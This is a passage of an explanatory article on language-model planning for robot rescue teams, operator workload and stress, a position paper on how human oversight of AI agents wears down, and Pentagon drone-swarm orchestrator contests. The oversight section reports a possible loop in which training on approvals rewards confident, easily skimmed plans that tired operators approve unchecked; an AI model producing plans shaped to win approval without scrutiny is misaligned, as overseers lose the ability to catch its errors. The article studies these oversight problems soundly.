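If a robot finds a trapped person, the team must eventually inspect the scene and, at the same time or afterward, carry out a rescue.

Experts write these formulas in advance. Before the robots start a task, the system then works through four steps:

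1. Software turns each formula into an automaton, a chart of the states a mission can be in and the tasks that lead from one state to the next. A sequence of tasks is acceptable only if it ends in a state that counts as complete.
2. A search program looks for acceptable sequences and divides the tasks among groups of robots.
3. The language model breaks each task into steps, using the most similar case from a library of emergency plans. It lists the skills and resources each step needs and which steps must come first, and it can propose several versions.
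4. An optimiser picks a version and assigns its steps to robots that have the right skills. It also makes sure that no robot has to do two steps at once.

The optimiser limits risk as well. It adds up the estimated chance of failure of every step it assigns:

Σ(1 − p) ≤ ε

Here p is a step's estimated chance of success and ε is the most risk the team will accept. Three steps with success chances of 95, 90 and 90 percent have failure chances that add up to 0.25, so the optimiser would reject a plan containing all three if the limit were 0.2.

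The operator can correct the results at several points, from the labels on detected objects to the final assignment of robots. During the mission, the software tracks completed tasks on the automaton and can detect when there is no longer an acceptable way to finish.

In simulation, this system completed 96 percent of tasks, compared with 76 percent for the best of seven other planners that use language models.

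### What a formal check can't catch

These checks can catch a plan that starts a rescue without an inspection, assigns a wheeled vehicle to a valve that only a legged robot can operate, or sends one robot to two places at once. In each case the software can compare the plan with a written rule or a list of the robots' abilities.

It has no such record of what the operator meant. If the model picks the wrong red-roofed building, the drones can inspect it, carry out a rescue and monitor the result without breaking a rule, even though the operator meant a different building.

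The robots can also follow every rule and still act on the wrong objects. Chen, Zhu and colleagues describe one case in which the software labelled a container of disinfectant as a fire extinguisher, and another in which it classed green smoke, a sign of a toxic gas fire, as a useful resource. Human operators corrected both mistakes.

The rules themselves may be wrong. The researchers write that their formula for a chemical plant puts rescues before all other tasks. But no clause in the printed formula mentions both a rescue and a fire, so it doesn't appear to make firefighting wait for rescues. Another part of the software may enforce the priority. A check against the formula alone would not reveal the gap, because such a check assumes the formula is correct.

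### Experts and beginners with the same system

Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested their system with 18 volunteers, three of whom had relevant professional expertise. After training, each worked through three scenarios of increasing difficulty, and the researchers compared planning by hand with planning through the system. They don't name the language model in their main account of this study. In a separate trial with real robots, they used Qwen3-8B, a small model.

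With the system, non-experts planned in 48 seconds instead of 101, and the average quality of their plans rose from 7.9 to 9.0. Experts' plans scored 9.8 with the system. The scale seems to run to 10, and a high score means close agreement with experts' answers.

Experts also interacted with the system more than non-experts, an average of 1.1 times compared with 0.3, but the comparison is tentative because there were only three experts. The researchers attributed the difference to non-experts' unfamiliarity with the field. The novices in Jiang and colleagues' study interrupted their robot too soon, but they could see it stop or approach a wall. A beginner reading a plan for a chemical fire has no such cue. Beginners may therefore be the least likely to question plans of this kind, although they save the most time by using them.

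It is hard to tell how much the operators' corrections contributed. In a separate test, removing human verification cut plan quality from 9.8 to 5.9 and the number of finished tasks from 97.6 to 57.4. Yet the non-experts scored 9.0 while hardly interacting with the system. Easier scenarios or a stronger language model might explain the difference. The choice of model matters. In another comparison, quality ranged from 2.6 with the smallest Qwen3 model to 9.2 with a large DeepSeek model.

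### Calm until the plan fails

The researchers also recorded the volunteers' heart rate and skin response, which tend to rise with stress. Both stayed fairly steady when the robots could carry out a plan without help. They rose when the robots couldn't find something the plan needed and the volunteer had to direct a search or work out an alternative with the language model. Heart rate can also rise with effort or excitement, so the readings don't prove that people were distressed.

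The researchers report an average of 11.2 percent less stress with the system than with manual planning. The abstract gives a 49 percent reduction in physiological stress, but in the body of the article that figure is the reduction in NASA-TLX ratings. An average may not be the most useful measure, because operators need spare attention most when a plan fails.

The system sometimes kept the operator busy. In an 11-minute simulation with 40 robots, it handled 41 tasks made up of 155 smaller steps. The single operator used the interface 140 times, or about once every five seconds, most often to identify or verify objects. At that pace nobody could study each decision for long, though Chen, Zhu and colleagues describe the operator's involvement as sparse.

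In the trial with real robots, three operators directed eight robots in a model plant measuring 16 by 14 metres. The robots completed all eight tasks, and each operator intervened about 16 times in ten minutes. There were fewer than three robots per operator, so the trial is better evidence for the planning method than for any saving in staff. The researchers acknowledge that their system assumes constant communication and robots that can reliably perform actions such as fetching water.

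### The argument that oversight wears people down

Both systems depend on a person to review the plan. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people get worse at this kind of review the more they use AI agents. Their position paper is about agents in general and doesn't discuss robot teams. Much of its evidence comes from software that writes code.

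The argument starts from the need to supervise agents while they work, because nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance and some mistakes are serious or impossible to undo. But agents produce plans and intermediate steps faster than people can review them, and people who are repeatedly asked for approval start giving it without paying close attention. Over time, people who hand their work to an agent also get less practice and lose the skill they need to judge the agent.

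Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, training will reward the confident, easily skimmed plans that a tired operator approves. Later versions of the agent may then produce more such plans, which people scrutinise even less. They present this loop as a possibility and don't measure it in a working system.

The paper answers three objections:

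- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** The researchers reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions and expects the person to follow a changing plan. They also think that agents are improving too quickly for people to adjust.
- **Better explanations and tools will solve the problem.** Mitchell and colleagues agree that these will help. But explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, as the convoy experiments suggested, and no interface can fix exhaustion or a lack of expertise.
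- **Better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary.** They reply that no one has demonstrated agents this dependable, and that different users want conflicting things. Training agents on people's ratings won't fix the problem if those people have stopped checking carefully.

The evidence for fatigue and inattention is stronger than the evidence for lasting loss of skill. In experiments with robot teams, people missed an agent's errors within a single session. Those sessions lasted a few hours at most, so they can't show what happens to an operator's skills after months of approving plans. The paper's evidence for long-term harm includes users' own reports and results from tasks such as essay writing.

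Several of the proposed remedies would suit robot teams. An organisation could plant known errors in plans to see whether operators catch them, and track whether operators spend less time on reviews while approving as much as before. It could also rotate staff and have them practise without the agent. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring of operators could turn into workplace surveillance.

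Another remedy is for operators to record their own decision before seeing the agent's. This may reduce over-reliance, but Dzindolet and colleagues' experiments suggest it could also increase under-reliance.

### Military orchestrators

In January 2026, the US Department of War offered up to $100 million in prizes for software that would let a commander direct many kinds of unmanned vehicles. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), this "orchestrator" should turn voice, text and touch commands into vehicle actions. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose Defense Autonomous Warfare Group helped launch the contest, wanted commanders to state in plain language the effects, limits, timing and priorities they intended, without clicking through menus. He also said that the person using the system must always understand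 what it is doing and why.

The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes a five-phase competition whose entrants included SpaceX and xAI. The phases go from software development to real-world tests, and the later ones include finding and engaging targets. Companies had to complete each phase to reach the next.

The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026) cites unnamed people who said OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm or choose targets. An OpenAI spokesperson said two partners had included the company's open-source model in their bids. A diagram in one bid, led by Applied Intuition, showed OpenAI's software between the operator and the machines, under the heading "Orchestrator".

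So far the public evidence consists mainly of plans and claims. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports the department's November 2026 announcement that the programme had "advanced". The announcement described the contest as a chance for companies to develop and demonstrate their software. An official said the programme was building capabilities that reduce operators' workload, but this is an aim rather than a measured result. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* cautions that military swarms remain largely unproven in combat and that voice commands might add another layer to the interface. The swarms at Fort Campbell used real vehicles, but their commanders chose from prepared tactics.

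Defence officials quoted by The Decoder want to limit generative AI to translating orders, not controlling how the drones behave. But a mistranslated order can still send the whole swarm on the wrong mission. For example, an order to "cover" a bridge could mean watching it or preparing to fire on anyone who crosses.
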